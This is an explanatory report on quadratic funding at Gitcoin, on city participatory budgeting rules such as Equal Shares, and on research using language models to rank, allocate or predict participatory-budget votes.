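Gitcoin's early detection took the predictive approach, starting from human judgments of a sample of accounts. Gitcoin's *Grants Round 12 Governance Brief* describes a semi-supervised algorithm, run by the engineering firm BlockScience, which learned from a few labelled accounts and many unlabelled ones. Gitcoin combined it with identity checks and project reviews, and paid community members to look at accounts the algorithm had flagged.

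According to Lessa Bernardineli, the most useful signals in 2021 were the date a donor joined GitHub and clusters of accounts that shared an internet address. Both can mislead, because somebody who has just discovered free software will have a new GitHub account, and students in one dormitory may share an address. Gitcoin admitted that it could not tell why a new user with new accounts was donating, only that the pattern looked like airdrop farming.

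The operators could adjust the algorithm's "aggressiveness" setting. A setting of 50% was meant to maximize overall accuracy, and lower settings were meant to reduce false accusations. In round 12 they set it to 30%, yet the combined process still flagged far more accounts than human judges would have, possibly because the other checks did much of the flagging.

The cost of having a person check a donor fell from $4.39 in round 12 to $1.42 in round 13. At the lower price, Gitcoin could have had someone check all 44,736 donors in round 14 for about $64,000. For round 15, it replaced BlockScience's model with a new scoring system.

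People made false accusations too. On 9 September 2022, early in round 15, a reviewer took down a project called Fileverse. Gitcoin's *Fileverse Grant Deactivation* says that the project was back within 24 hours, but its team was very upset about its reputation and about the timing, because donations at the start of a round can have an outsized effect on the final result.

### Real people who coordinate

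None of these counts includes collusion between real people, which is harder to see. Donors can trade support as voters could under Optimism's quadratic formula, and they gain more by it because the organiser squares the sum. In the simplest case in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020), two project owners have $100 each. If each donates to their own project, neither gets a match. If each instead gives $50 to both projects, the two projects receive (√50 + √50)² = $200 apiece, and each owner has doubled their money. (As in the original formula, the sponsor here pays the full match.)

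Here, too, a participant can gain money by cheating the others. If one owner gives the whole $100 to their own project and still receives the other owner's $50, their project ends up with about $291, while the other owner's project gets $50. In an example from Buterin and colleagues, 100 people each give $1,000 and split the proceeds, and a member who secretly gives nothing comes out about $800 ahead.

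Gitcoin's partners could punish cheating in later rounds, because Gitcoin had run eight rounds by December 2020 and the same projects could enter each one. The 2020 paper also finds that a larger group can still profit after some members drop out, if enough remain.

Identity checks don't help here because everybody involved is real. *Wash-building in contribution protocols is not a Sybil problem* extends the argument to networks of people who endorse each other's worthless work, which can form without any fake identities.

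### Identity scores

The most direct defence is to make fake accounts harder to create. At first Gitcoin gave donors who verified their identity a "trust bonus", a larger match on their gifts. Later it used Passport, a tool in which people collect "stamps", such as links to established accounts elsewhere, as evidence that they are real. In the October 2025 rounds, donors qualified with a stamp score above 15 or a score above 50 from Passport's machine-learning model, which rates accounts by their past transactions.

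*Concave is the New Linear* (2026) gives an idea of what happens without such a check by replaying votes in five blockchain communities, with each account's votes counted by their square root. On Uniswap, $74,900 spread over many accounts would have matched the power of all the honest voters, while the same money in one account would have reached 0.38% of it. The replay assumes that honest voters don't react, so a real attack might cost more.

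Making accounts more expensive reduces what an attacker can take only in proportion to the price. If an account costs c, the attacker's best plan is to donate another c from it, which yields 1/(2√c) of voting power per dollar. The organiser then squares the total voting power. With $2,000 and accounts at $10 each, an attacker can buy 100 accounts and donate $10 from each, for a total of $100,000 before scaling to the pool. If accounts cost $40, the same budget pays for 25 accounts with $40 in each, and the total is still $25,000. Meanwhile, an honest donor who wants to give $5 faces a check that costs a fraudster $40 to defeat.

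Honest donors give up time and privacy instead of money, and those with little digital history give up the most. Other ways of making fake accounts more expensive exclude different people. *Mechanisms to Prevent Sybil Attacks in On-Chain Quadratic Funding Grants* considers requiring every donor to lock up one ether, Ethereum's currency, until the round ends. That would shut out anyone who doesn't have one ether, while an attacker could borrow as much as the attack required.

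### Discounts for donors who give alike

The other defences change the formula and leave the accounts alone. Expanding the square shows that each pair of donors to a project adds 2√(cᵢcⱼ) to its match. A hundred donors giving $1 each form 4,950 pairs, and each pair adds $2, which gives the earlier figure of $9,900.

Pairwise-bounded matching limits how much match any one pair of donors can generate across the whole round. The organiser multiplies the match a pair would otherwise generate by M/(M + tᵢⱼ), where tᵢⱼ is the sum of √(cᵢcⱼ) over all the projects they both support and M is a constant. With M at $1, two people who each give $1 to a single shared project generate $1 of match instead of $2. If they each give $1 to the same nine projects, they generate $1.80 instead of $18. However much they give, their match stays below $2.

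This is effective against two owners who back each other with large sums. It is much weaker against fake accounts, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of accounts. A hundred fakes that give $1 each to one project still produce $4,950, as much as a hundred strangers who share only that interest. It also penalises friends who sincerely like the same nine projects. dwddao and colleagues credit the method with a 20% to 30% reduction in "dominance", a term they do not define.

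Cluster matching adjusts for groups of donors instead of pairs. An extreme version would sort donors by what they support and treat each group as one donor. If the hundred donors of $1 all belonged to one group, the project would receive (√100)², or $100, which includes no match. If they were split evenly between two groups, it would receive $200. It would receive the full $10,000 only if each donor belonged to a different group. Gitcoin's recent rounds used a milder form called connection-oriented cluster matching (COCM), which reduces the effect of donors who resemble one another without treating them as a single donor.

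Giveth, a donation platform that ran two rounds for Gitcoin in October 2025, relied heavily on COCM. Giveth's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025) reports that the organisers also looked for sybils by hand, but that removing the ones they found made no practical difference after COCM was applied. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well COCM handled the sybils they missed. An attacker who knows the rule can make each fake account give to a different mix of projects.

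Recon, a seemingly honest maker of developer tools, also complained in the results thread. It had spent a lot of time promoting its campaign and came fifth in donations and 13th in number of donors, but 28th in matching money. Giveth replied that only nine of Recon's donations, worth about $150, had been eligible for matching, and that four of the nine came from people who had donated to nothing else, whose donations COCM discounts steeply. So the eligibility rules, which included the identity scores and a $1 minimum, were the main reason Recon received so little matching money. It is unclear from the exchange whether the other donors were fakes or ordinary people who had never heard of Passport.

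Both rules are likely to hurt a project that brings in newcomers, since its supporters have no identity score and came to support only that project. Small towns, language communities and groups of colleagues face a related difficulty, because their members really do resemble one another. Buterin and colleagues called it a bit of a paradox that quadratic funding is meant to strengthen communities, yet works as intended only when donors lack strong ties outside the scheme. They thought the right response would differ between a town where everyone knows everyone and a blockchain community of strangers.

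### Does the match follow value or popularity?

In round 12, Gitcoin capped each project at 2.5% of the pool, which suggests that it didn't fully trust the formula's largest allocations. Ten of the 758 projects hit the cap, and the $414,000 they would have received above it went to the other 748. These figures are rough and predate the removal of suspected fraud, but they imply that the ten projects would have taken more than half the money without the cap.

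This concentration has a reasonable defence. The formula is supposed to find and reward broad support, which ordinary fundraising misses because of free-riding. On this view, the formula is working as intended when popular projects win, and a cap discards information that the donors supplied.

The defence is sound only to the extent that people know what benefits them. Millions may depend on a code library they have never heard of, and the formula gives the library nothing for those users, whereas people who use a wallet or block explorer see its name on the screen. A project can also gain donors through marketing without becoming more useful. Fileverse's worry about missing the first day suggests that early success attracts further donations. dwddao and colleagues describe donors and projects as tired out by "grueling two-week sprints".

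The October 2025 results offer some evidence that the funding was not a simple popularity contest. In the round for developer tools, ten projects reached the $10,000 limit on matching funds. Human Passport had about 600 donors, but DeVouch reached the limit with 29 and snekmate, a library few people outside programming would know, with about 63. Because all ten received the same match, those with fewer donors automatically had a higher match per donor. Comparing that figure among the ten therefore can't show which had more diverse supporters, though Giveth took a high match per donor as a sign of diversity.

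As with Optimism's rounds, no independent measure of worth can settle the question. Unlike badgeholders, Gitcoin's donors put in their own money, but not much relative to the sums they directed. Gitcoin's *Case studies* reports 1,286 donors and $300,000 of matching in the two October rounds. Each donor therefore directed an average of $233 of other people's money, and any gift above $1 could count.

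### Several methods, then a change of purpose

By 2025 Gitcoin had stopped relying on quadratic funding alone. Gitcoin (2026) describes Gitcoin Grants 23, in April 2025, as its first round to use both quadratic and retroactive funding, with about $1.3 million from the pool and $95,278 from donations. Quadratic funding went to 235 projects, mostly at an early stage, and retroactive funding went to 30 that were more established.

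Gitcoin Grants 24 divided its money among six subject areas, each run by organisers who knew the field. By Gitcoin's count, it used six funding methods at once. Outside partners supplied $632,500 of the roughly $1.8 million. One programme paid 19 projects as they reached agreed milestones. People evaluated them, and AI helped with the analysis. The tooling round ended with retroactive rewards, according to *GG24 Public Goods Tooling Development Round* (2026). Gitcoin Grants 24 also included a contest in which AI models predicted human judgments of worth.

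Quadratic funding thus became a smaller part of Gitcoin's work, used alongside other methods. The two October rounds had 1,286 donors, compared with 44,736 in round 14. Some of that drop is welcome, because many of the earlier donors gave in the hope of receiving free tokens. The 2025 rounds also covered only 64 selected projects. The drop is still a concern because quadratic funding's claim to fairness depends on broad participation.

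Early in 2026, *Gitcoin d/acc 2026 Funding Initiative* (Mathilda DV.eth, 2026) proposed replacing the large general rounds with smaller campaigns that would have selected applicants, explicit criteria and payment by milestones. A committee, a council of experts or some mix of voting and expert review would choose the winners. One reader asked whether matching funds for the campaigns really totalled only $150,000 when Gitcoin was spending over $1 million on operations. *Q1 2026 Budget Report* (MathildaDV, 2026) then confirmed that Gitcoin was closing the Grants programme in the second quarter.

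The plan changed again soon after the replacement began. MathildaDV (2026) announced in *Q2 2026 Budget Report* that Gitcoin would build an app to draw people towards local shops, events and volunteering, and would move its funding from free software to local public goods such as jobs, mutual aid and physical space. Gitcoin still had $10.2 million in its matching pool in July 2026 (Gitcoin, 2026). It planned a first local round for October and said it would keep offering quadratic funding, now to people outside the blockchain world.

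The notes published as *Transition Stewards Meetings* attribute the decision to weak demand for public goods funding, overexpansion and the lack of a sustainable income, so fraud does not seem to have driven it. As with Optimism's pause, a sponsor's change of direction is poor evidence about the method it had been using. But the move to towns raises the problem Buterin and colleagues identified in 2018, because neighbours who know each other, share interests and give to the same few causes are the donors that Gitcoin's latest formula discounts most.

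## City participatory budgeting: who votes and how votes become projects

Participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to divide public money, began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 1989, long before Gitcoin turned to towns. More than 7,000 cities now use it, according to *Participatory budgeting moves beyond the pilot stage in Albuquerque* (Frederick, 2026). The City of Cambridge's *Participatory Budgeting* says over 1,500, so the total probably depends on what counts as participatory budgeting. Unlike Gitcoin's donors, residents don't have to give any of their own money to vote.

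### From proposal to construction

In the first programmes, which relied on meetings, city councils chose the projects after rounds of discussion with residents' representatives, according to *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* (2024). Recent programmes usually leave the final choice to a vote, often online. People at a meeting can hear objections and merge two weak ideas into a better one, but they need a free evening to attend. An online ballot takes a few minutes and can reach far more people, but voters can only choose from the projects listed.

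Aarau, a Swiss town of about 22,000 people, used both in 2023. According to *Stadtidee*, the town's final report (Odermatt, Good and Najdl, 2025), people submitted 161 ideas in five weeks. Seven town employees checked whether the ideas were feasible, and the proposers met at an "ideas exchange" to improve their ideas or team up. Thirty-three ideas reached the ballot and 17 won. The winning proposers then had about 18 months to carry out their ideas.

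By the end of 2024 they had completed nine, including film nights at the swimming pool and a shared wardrobe. Five needed more time. The town had dropped the other three, including public bicycle pumps that proved too expensive and a community field that nobody could find land for. All three had passed the feasibility check, which illustrates how hard it is to judge plans in advance, a problem retroactive funding is meant to avoid. Aarau also spent about 59,000 francs on outside help, publicity and events to give away 50,000, although a first attempt with a research project attached was bound to be expensive.

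### Does the vote change what a city builds?

Poland has more than half of Europe's participatory budgeting programmes, according to *Citizens' budgets are quietly transforming Poland's cities, towns and villages* (MacRae, 2025). Sopot was the first Polish city to try one, in 2011, and the law now requires large cities to let residents decide at least 0.5% of the budget. The share in Poland is generally below 2%, compared with 2% to 10% in Brazil. In 2024 Kraków spent 46 million złoty (€10.8 million) on 163 of 1,100 proposals. After an earlier vote there, a badly kept car park became a public park.

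It is harder to say whether residents are better off than if the council had spent the money. Milena Kowalska, a councillor in the Polish town of Ostrów Wielkopolski, told Democracy Technologies that these votes sometimes pay for things that belong in the ordinary budget, such as school facilities. In those cases the vote may only change which account the money comes from. Any effect on a whole city's welfare would also be hard to detect, because the votes decide less than 2% of spending.

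Some cities have become less willing to fund participatory budgeting. Cambridge, Massachusetts, halved its fund to $500,000 for its 13th annual cycle (Metcalf, 2026, *Cambridge halves participatory budgeting to $500,000 as 13th annual cycle kicks off*). In November 2026, Portland, Oregon, voted on whether residents should decide how to spend 2% of the city's discretionary budget, and early returns showed 67% against (OPB, 2026, *Portland 'participatory budget' ballot measure failing in early returns*). Supporters had raised more than $1 million for their campaign, while the mayor and the public safety unions had argued that the plan could mean further cuts to critical departments.

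### Who votes

Anyone with a Swiss social insurance number could vote in Aarau, and only 1,330 of the voters lived in the town, about 6% of all residents, including young children. Pournaras (2025), in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience*, counts 1,703 voters in total and 14,310 eligible people, which suggests a turnout of 12%, but this figure includes voters from outside the town. The town had hoped for 5,000 voters. Its identity check would have stopped most fake accounts, but it did not stop outsiders, and Odermatt and colleagues worried about what would happen if outsiders ever outnumbered locals.

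The average voter in Aarau was 43, and more women than men voted. The town had opened the vote to foreigners and aimed much of its publicity at young people who cannot vote in ordinary elections. Even so, Swiss citizens cast 91% of the votes and took part at a higher rate than foreigners. New York goes further and lets anyone aged 11 or over vote, according to WNYC's *The vote is in for The People's Money*.

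Turnout has not followed one trend. The figures below come from Zambrano, Contet and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting*.

| City | Earlier vote | Later vote | Change in voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 95,899 (2021) | 75,255 (2024) | −22% |
| Wrocław | 67,103 (2016) | 53,801 (2018) | −20% |
| Toulouse | 4,532 (2022) | 7,260 (2024) | +60% |

Warsaw's fund grew from €5.8 million to €7.1 million over the same period, but more money did not bring in more voters. By July 2026, Super Express' *Kryzys Budżetu Obywatelskiego w Warszawie* was describing a crisis. Gdańsk also offered more money that year and received fewer votes, as trojmiasto.pl's *Budżet Obywatelski 2027 w Gdańsku* (2026) reports. In Toruń, however, the number of voters rose 30% in 2024 to over 14,000, according to the City of Toruń (2024).

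### Schools and other organised groups

When few people vote, a group that can mobilise its supporters has a large advantage. Kowalska thinks no group does this as well as schools. A head teacher who wants a playground can ask hundreds of parents to vote for it, while a resident who wants a bench can ask only friends and neighbours. In Elbląg, where 10,752 people voted in 2026, a project for a technical school won the city-wide contest by two votes, according to portEl.pl's *Znamy wyniki głosowania w XV edycji Budżetu Obywatelskiego*.

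Glider training once won the most votes in Kraków's participatory budget. The city's deputy mayor, quoted in Radio Kraków's *Budżet obywatelski 2016*, found it hard to see this as something residents needed, and said that low turnout lets lobbying groups push controversial projects through.

Ostrów Wielkopolski reserves about 20% of its fund for educational projects, so that schools mostly compete with each other, and another 20% for green or "revitalisation" projects. A ban on campaigning would make little sense, because parents who vote for their own school's playground are doing what the programme invites them to do. Gdynia, by contrast, rewards mobilisation by giving extra projects to the districts with the highest turnout, according to the city's *Ewaluacja Budżetu Obywatelskiego 2025*. This may encourage people to vote, but it also sends more money to neighbourhoods that are already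 well organised.

### Lists of hundreds of projects

City ballots can be as long as the one that exhausted Optimism's badgeholders. Gdańsk offered 331 projects in 2026. Katowice put 214 of 268 proposals to the vote, according to netTG.pl's *Budżet Obywatelski Katowic 2026*. Kraków had 494 district projects and 99 citywide projects in a vote described in Radio Kraków's *Budżet Obywatelski Województwa Małopolskiego*.

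Cities often limit how many projects a person may choose. In 2024, voters in Toulouse could pick three out of 183. Such a ballot is quick to fill in, but finding the best three still requires looking through all 183. Aarau's voters had only 33 projects to consider, and they rated how well informed they felt at 5.87 out of 10 on average.

A long list probably favours projects that people already know. Hundreds of families know a school's name before any campaign begins, but vote totals don't show how much of a project's support came from a familiar name, campaigning or a good idea. Position on the list may matter too. A city could test this cheaply by randomising the order of projects for each online voter and comparing how many votes each project receives in different positions.

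Cities can instead shorten the list before the vote. Cambridge took months to cut more than 1,300 ideas to 20. Voters then have fewer projects to compare, but whoever draws up the list makes most of the choice. Zambrano and colleagues describe this stage as obscure and poorly documented in most cities, and they tested machine predictions as an aid to it. In Kraków, a resident who had submitted ideas for years complained that officials had rejected many proposals without giving a reason.

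### The usual rule and the Method of Equal Shares

Most cities choose the winning projects by what researchers call the greedy rule. Officials fund the project with the most votes, then the next, and so on until the money runs out. If a project costs more than the amount left, they skip it and try the next one.

Suppose a town has 100 voters and a budget of 100,000. Sixty voters want projects A and B, which cost 50,000 each. The other 40 want project C, which costs 40,000. A and B get 60 votes each, so the town spends its whole budget on them and the other 40 voters get nothing.

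Piotr Skowron, a mathematician at the University of Warsaw, and his colleagues developed the Method of Equal Shares to avoid this. Each voter starts with the same credit, in this case 1,000, which exists only for the calculation. Officials again begin with the most popular projects, but they fund a project only if the people who voted for it have enough credit left between them to pay for it. Supporters split the cost equally. If some have too little left, they pay what they can and the others cover the difference.

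A and B are tied, so suppose a random draw puts A first. A's 60 supporters pay 833 each and keep 167 each, or 10,000 in total, which is too little for B. The 40 supporters of C then pay 1,000 each.

| | Usual rule | Equal Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | A and B | A and C |
| Money spent | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| Voters with no project they wanted | 40 | 0 |
| Funded projects each voter wanted, added up over all voters | 120 | 100 |

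The leftover 10,000 stays unspent because B costs far more than that. Suppose the ballot also included benches for 10,000, which 20 of the 60 wanted. Those 20 would have only 3,333 left between them. Wieliczka, a Polish town, handled such cases with a procedure set out in *Evaluation of Project Performance in Participatory Budgeting* (2023). Officials repeatedly raise each voter's credit by one unit and redo the whole calculation until no other project would fit within the budget. If a step takes the total over budget, they go back to the previous result. In this example, the 20 voters can afford the benches once the credit reaches 1,334, and A, C and the benches cost exactly 100,000.

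The method rests on a particular idea of what a group of voters is owed. Thach, Sha and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules*, give a formal version. Take a group of N people out of n voters who all support the same set of projects, P. With a budget of b, they have a claim if their proportional share would cover the cost:

(N/n) × b ≥ cost of P

A standard called extended justified representation requires that at least one member of every such group voted for at least as many funded projects as P contains. The 40 supporters of C just qualify as a group, because 40% of the 100,000 budget is 40,000, but the usual rule funds nothing they voted for. A stricter standard would protect every member of the group, but in some elections no allocation can meet it.

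The University of Warsaw describes a case from Warsaw in 2021 in which 4.5% of voters supported a better running track at a primary school. The track would have cost 3.2% of the budget, so these voters' proportional share would have covered it, but it lost. However, each person could vote for up to ten projects, so many of them may have got something else they wanted.

### Wieliczka's million złoty

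In April 2023, Wieliczka became the first town to use Equal Shares, dividing 1 million złoty (about €220,000) among environmental projects. Supporters explained the rule to residents in simple terms. In Radio Kraków's *W Wieliczce startuje Ekologiczny Budżet Obywatelski*, the computer scientist Piotr Faliszewski says that the cheaper a project is, the fewer votes it needs.

The vote drew 6,586 people. *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (2023), by a team that included Skowron, compares the outcome with what the usual rule would have produced from the same ballots.

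| | Equal Shares | Usual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Projects funded, out of 64 | 30 | 23 |
| Voters with no project they chose | 18% | 28% |
| Funded projects per voter, among those they chose | 1.61 | 1.47 |
| Longest distance from a resident to a funded project | 3.4 km | 6.1 km |

In the invented example, Equal Shares lowered the total number of projects that voters got. In Wieliczka it raised the total by replacing four projects, most of them expensive, with 11 others. The people who made this comparison had helped design the method, and residents might have voted differently under the usual rule, but the gap in the share of voters left with nothing is large.

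The credits were less equal in practice than the method's name suggests. Each voter started with about 151 złoty, but officials had to raise this to 313 to use up the budget, which brought the total credit to more than 2 million złoty. Much of it couldn't be spent because half of the voters had chosen only one project and had nothing else to support if it lost. The 18% who got nothing had no say in where the money went, while others directed up to 313 złoty each.

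Some of the results were hard to explain to the losers. Supporters of a "green lesson" project had 49,998 złoty left, and it cost 50,000. Supporters of an ecological path had 93,900 left and needed 100,000. Of the path's supporters, 43% had also voted for a more popular scheme to replant green areas, which used up 40,000 złoty of their credit. If enough of them had left the planting off their ballots and let other people pay for it, they might have got both. This is the same free-riding that keeps Bob and Sally from building their radio station, although the University of Warsaw describes the method as resistant to manipulation. It would be risky, since voters would have to guess which projects would be funded without their votes.

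Świecie, another Polish town, adopted the method five months later and required people to vote for at least three projects so that fewer credits would be wasted. Projects also needed a minimum level of support, according to *Świecie 2023*. One project cost 48.2% of the budget and needed votes from about 16% of voters, a third of that percentage. It got 14.7%, so officials excluded it before the calculation began. Seventeen of the 22 projects won.

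### Aarau's ten points

On Aarau's ballot, voters showed how much they wanted each project by dividing ten points among at least three projects. The city then used Equal Shares to choose the winners from those points. Pournaras, who studied the vote, says the minimum of three was meant to stop people from giving all their points to one project. Voters could still split their points 8, 1 and 1, but few did.

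According to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*, the usual rule would have funded seven projects, all city-wide or in the central district. Equal Shares funded 17, with some in every district. Most winners were cheap for the number of points they received. The most expensive winner, the film nights, cost 10,000 francs.

Pournaras reports that people surveyed before and after the vote preferred methods like Equal Shares to the usual rule and thought them fairer, including those whose projects had lost. This is encouraging, but 3,593 people answered the first survey and only 808 the second, and those who enjoyed the process may have been more willing to reply. The town had also promoted the method. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) describes how the town's website explained Equal Shares before the vote and afterwards showed how the money had reached every district.

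Odermatt and colleagues reported that the method was not easy to explain or understand. They concluded that in any future round, both proposers and voters would have to know about it and understand how it works.

### Choosing a rule means choosing what is fair

Researchers who recount real votes tend to find Equal Shares fairer than the usual rule. *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (Nelissen, 2023) compared it with a version of that rule on 35 votes. Equal Shares did better on every measure of fairness, with slightly lower total satisfaction. Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion from a larger collection of city votes. However, Nelissen's measures include proportionality and equality, which Equal Shares is designed to improve. The recounts show that the method works as intended, but a town still has to decide whether it wants proportional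 results.

The usual rule has reasonable arguments for it, including that it is easy to explain and check. One large park may also do more good than ten small projects, and *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* finds that Equal Shares often drops one of the four most popular projects. In the invented town, Equal Shares makes 60 people give up a second project so that 40 can have their first. People can agree on these facts and still disagree about whether public money should satisfy as many wishes as possible or give every taxpayer something back.

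The rule also affects how much an organised group can win. Suppose a school gets its supporters to cast 30% of the ballots while everyone else's votes are scattered. Under the usual rule, the school's projects could come first and take most of the money. Equal Shares would limit them to roughly 30% of the budget, or somewhat more once officials raise the credits. Most residents of these towns did not vote, and neither rule sets money aside for them.

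Many cities depart from simple majority rule by giving each district its own budget, which protects people who live near each other. It does less for cyclists or wheelchair users, who are spread across the city and may be a minority in every district. Faliszewski and colleagues found that a proportional rule often makes district budgets unnecessary, because any group that votes alike can get a share of the budget wherever its members live.

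Aarau asked people about the projects and about the voting rule, Equal Shares. They rated using the rule again at an average of 6.49 on a scale of 1 to 10.

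## AI in participatory budgeting: sorting proposals, predicting ballots and voting for residents

Public bodies already use AI when they consult residents, mostly for routine tasks. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) covers 50 cases from 22 countries. The most widespread uses are making sense of large numbers of comments, answering residents' questions and translating. Researchers have tested giving AI more of the decision, from ranking proposals before a vote to filling in the ballots.

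### Ranking proposals before the vote

A city with a thousand proposals could save time if it knew roughly which ones residents would support. Zambrano and colleagues tried to predict this for six votes in Toulouse, Wrocław and Warsaw. They used each project's title, category, district and cost, and the results of the city's previous votes, but no personal data about voters.

They first gave the whole list to two large language models (AI systems trained on text), OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large 3, and asked them to pick the most popular projects. The models' choices were close to random, and adding the previous vote's winners made the choices worse.

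The team got better results by asking for an estimate of each project's votes separately and ranking the estimates. The models usually did best when they also received the most similar projects from the previous vote, with the number of votes each had won. To score a ranking, the team used Kendall's tau, which takes every pair of projects and computes

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

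A random ranking scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2.

| Vote | Best τ, older statistical methods | Best τ, language models | Pairs the best language model put in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toulouse 2024 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 70% |
| Wrocław 2017 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 77% |
| Wrocław 2018 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 74% |
| Warsaw 2022 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 77% |
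| Warsaw 2023 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 78% |
| Warsaw 2024 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 77% |

The table overstates how well both kinds of method would work for a city, because it shows whichever version did best in each vote, and a city would have to choose one in advance. Even so, the language models' results clearly reflect some of what residents like.

That is still not accurate enough to cut a list safely. Toulouse funded 72 of 183 projects. When the models also had the full project descriptions, they ranked the lowest-placed winner between 140th and 164th. To keep every winner, Toulouse would have had to keep at least three-quarters of the list. The test was also easier than the real job in one respect, because all the projects had already passed the cities' own checks. The researchers could not get the proposals that officials had rejected.

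Zambrano and colleagues wanted residents to make the final decision, and thought that organisers and residents might find it hard to accept a tool that could replace the vote. Their method favours the status quo. If a city built a popular playground last year, an identical proposal would score well this year, even if residents didn't need a second one. Zambrano and colleagues did not test whether proposers could raise their scores by copying the wording of past winners. They recommend using the predictions as one factor among several, with people reviewing the ranking.

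A project cut from the list gets no votes, so nobody finds out whether the prediction was wrong. If the city then trains the next model on the results, the training data covers only projects that an earlier model ranked highly. A city could check the predictions by putting a few randomly chosen low-ranked proposals on the ballot.

### Writing the rule that counts the votes

Residents can also cast every vote themselves while AI designs the rule that uses their votes to choose projects. In LLMRule, a system by Thach and colleagues, GPT-4o mini writes short programs that give each project a score, and the city funds the highest-scoring projects first until the money runs out. The system repeatedly tests the programs on past votes, keeps the best and asks the model to combine or modify them.

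The researchers defined "best" by scoring each rule on past votes. A rule's score for a vote is the satisfaction it gives voters, as a fraction of the maximum possible, minus 1 if its fairness score is below a threshold. To calculate the fairness score, they consider every group of voters large enough to have a claim to some set of projects. For each group, they divide what the member who got least received by what the group was owed, capping the result at 1. The fairness score is the average of these results.

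The team used data from 617 real elections and trained the system only on small ones. The results below cover 225 elections with at least 1,000 voters each, in which people approved projects without giving them points. Satisfaction means the amount of money spent on projects a voter approved.

| Rule | Satisfaction | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Usual rule (most votes first) | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Equal Shares, with a method for spending leftover money | 0.80 | 0.93 |
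| LLMRule | 0.81 | 0.90 |

LLMRule scored slightly higher than Equal Shares on satisfaction and slightly lower on fairness. When the researchers instead measured satisfaction by the number of projects, a simple greedy rule did almost as well as LLMRule (0.984 against 0.986) and was fairer (0.967 against 0.941). So the case for a machine-written rule depends on whether a voter who got one expensive park is better off than one who got three sets of benches, which a city would have to decide.

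One advantage of this approach is that the result can be a formula short enough for anyone to check. If v of n voters support a project that costs c, and the budget is b, one of the generated rules gives it a score of

√(v/n) / (1 + c/b)

In the invented town from the discussion of Equal Shares, 60 of 100 voters want projects A and B, at 50,000 each, and the other 40 want C, at 40,000. The budget is 100,000. A and B score 0.52 and C scores 0.45, so the town funds A and B, and C's supporters again get nothing. The formula uses only vote totals and costs, so it cannot account for the same 60 people wanting both winners. Its penalty for expensive projects may make it fairer on average, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular minority will get anything.

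### Choosing projects without seeing the votes

A language model can also do the choosing. Damle and Faltings (2025), in *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, tested two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on 24 small budgeting exercises, each with 10 or 20 projects and about 75 voters recruited online. The models had to choose projects within a budget of $400,000 or $500,000, working from one of three kinds of information:

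- the actual votes
- the votes rewritten as ordinary sentences
- no votes, only details such as each voter's age, sex and education

The benchmark was a simple procedure that funds the projects with the most votes per dollar. On average, the models achieved 67% of the benchmark's total satisfaction when given the votes, 70% when given the sentences and 68% when given no votes. Damle and Faltings take this as a sign that language models can infer what a community wants.

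A less flattering explanation is that the models used the votes poorly when they had them. In one case, Llama stopped after spending $137,000 of a $500,000 budget. In another, its explanation described cutting an unaffordable list to three projects, but its final answer still contained all five, which cost $815,825. About a fifth of the answers based on actual votes exceeded the budget or broke the required format. The best set-up, in which Qwen treated the task as an optimisation problem, reached 90% with votes and 82% without, so the votes did help when a model used them well.

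Damle and Faltings also compared the projects the models expected to be popular with those that were. The top three-quarters of each list overlapped by between 49% and 73%. Much of this overlap would be expected by chance, since two random selections of 15 projects out of 20 would share about 11, or 75% of each selection. Even if the overlap is measured against all the projects on either list, the figure expected by chance is about 60%.

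Newer models can avoid the arithmetic mistakes by running an ordinary program to do the sums. They would still have to predict people's preferences from their age, sex and education, and two women of 40 with the same degree may disagree about whether the town needs a running track.

### Predicting each person's ballot

Researchers can build a separate model of each participant instead of guessing what a whole community wants. An early example was WeBuildAI, a 2019 project led by Min Kyung Lee, in which people connected with a Pittsburgh food charity built simple models of how they thought donations should be shared out. They compared pairs of possible recipients or wrote rules, using a fixed set of factors such as distance and poverty. For each donation, the models ranked the recipients and a voting rule combined the rankings.

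Language models don't need a fixed set of factors and can read a proposal for film nights at the swimming pool without anybody first turning it into numbers. But participants can no longer check a short list of weights to see why their model picks one option over another.

*LLM Voting* (2024) tested language models on participatory budgeting ballots and found that the order in which projects appeared affected their votes. Order also influences people, but the experiment did not measure by how much, so it can't show whether models or people are affected more. Giving a model a persona, a description of the person it stood for, made its choice of topics more like people's, but made its balance between self-interest and the interests of others less like theirs. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random, produced more varied ballots that matched human ones less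 well. Zambrano and colleagues report that accuracy for individual voters was low and that the models' overall ranking of projects reached a τ of 0.41, similar to their result without any voter data.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) gives models better information about each person. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers chose between pairs of policies taken from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3, on some of these choices and tested them on others. The models predicted individual choices better than a rule that assumed everyone always supports their own side's policies. Zambrano and colleagues put the accuracy at 68% to 77%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

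Accuracy was slightly lower when both policies came from the same candidate. City ballots resemble that harder case, because proposals for benches or bicycle pumps have no party label. The predictions were more useful as a supplement to human answers. Adding them to the answers of a random sample of participants gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone.

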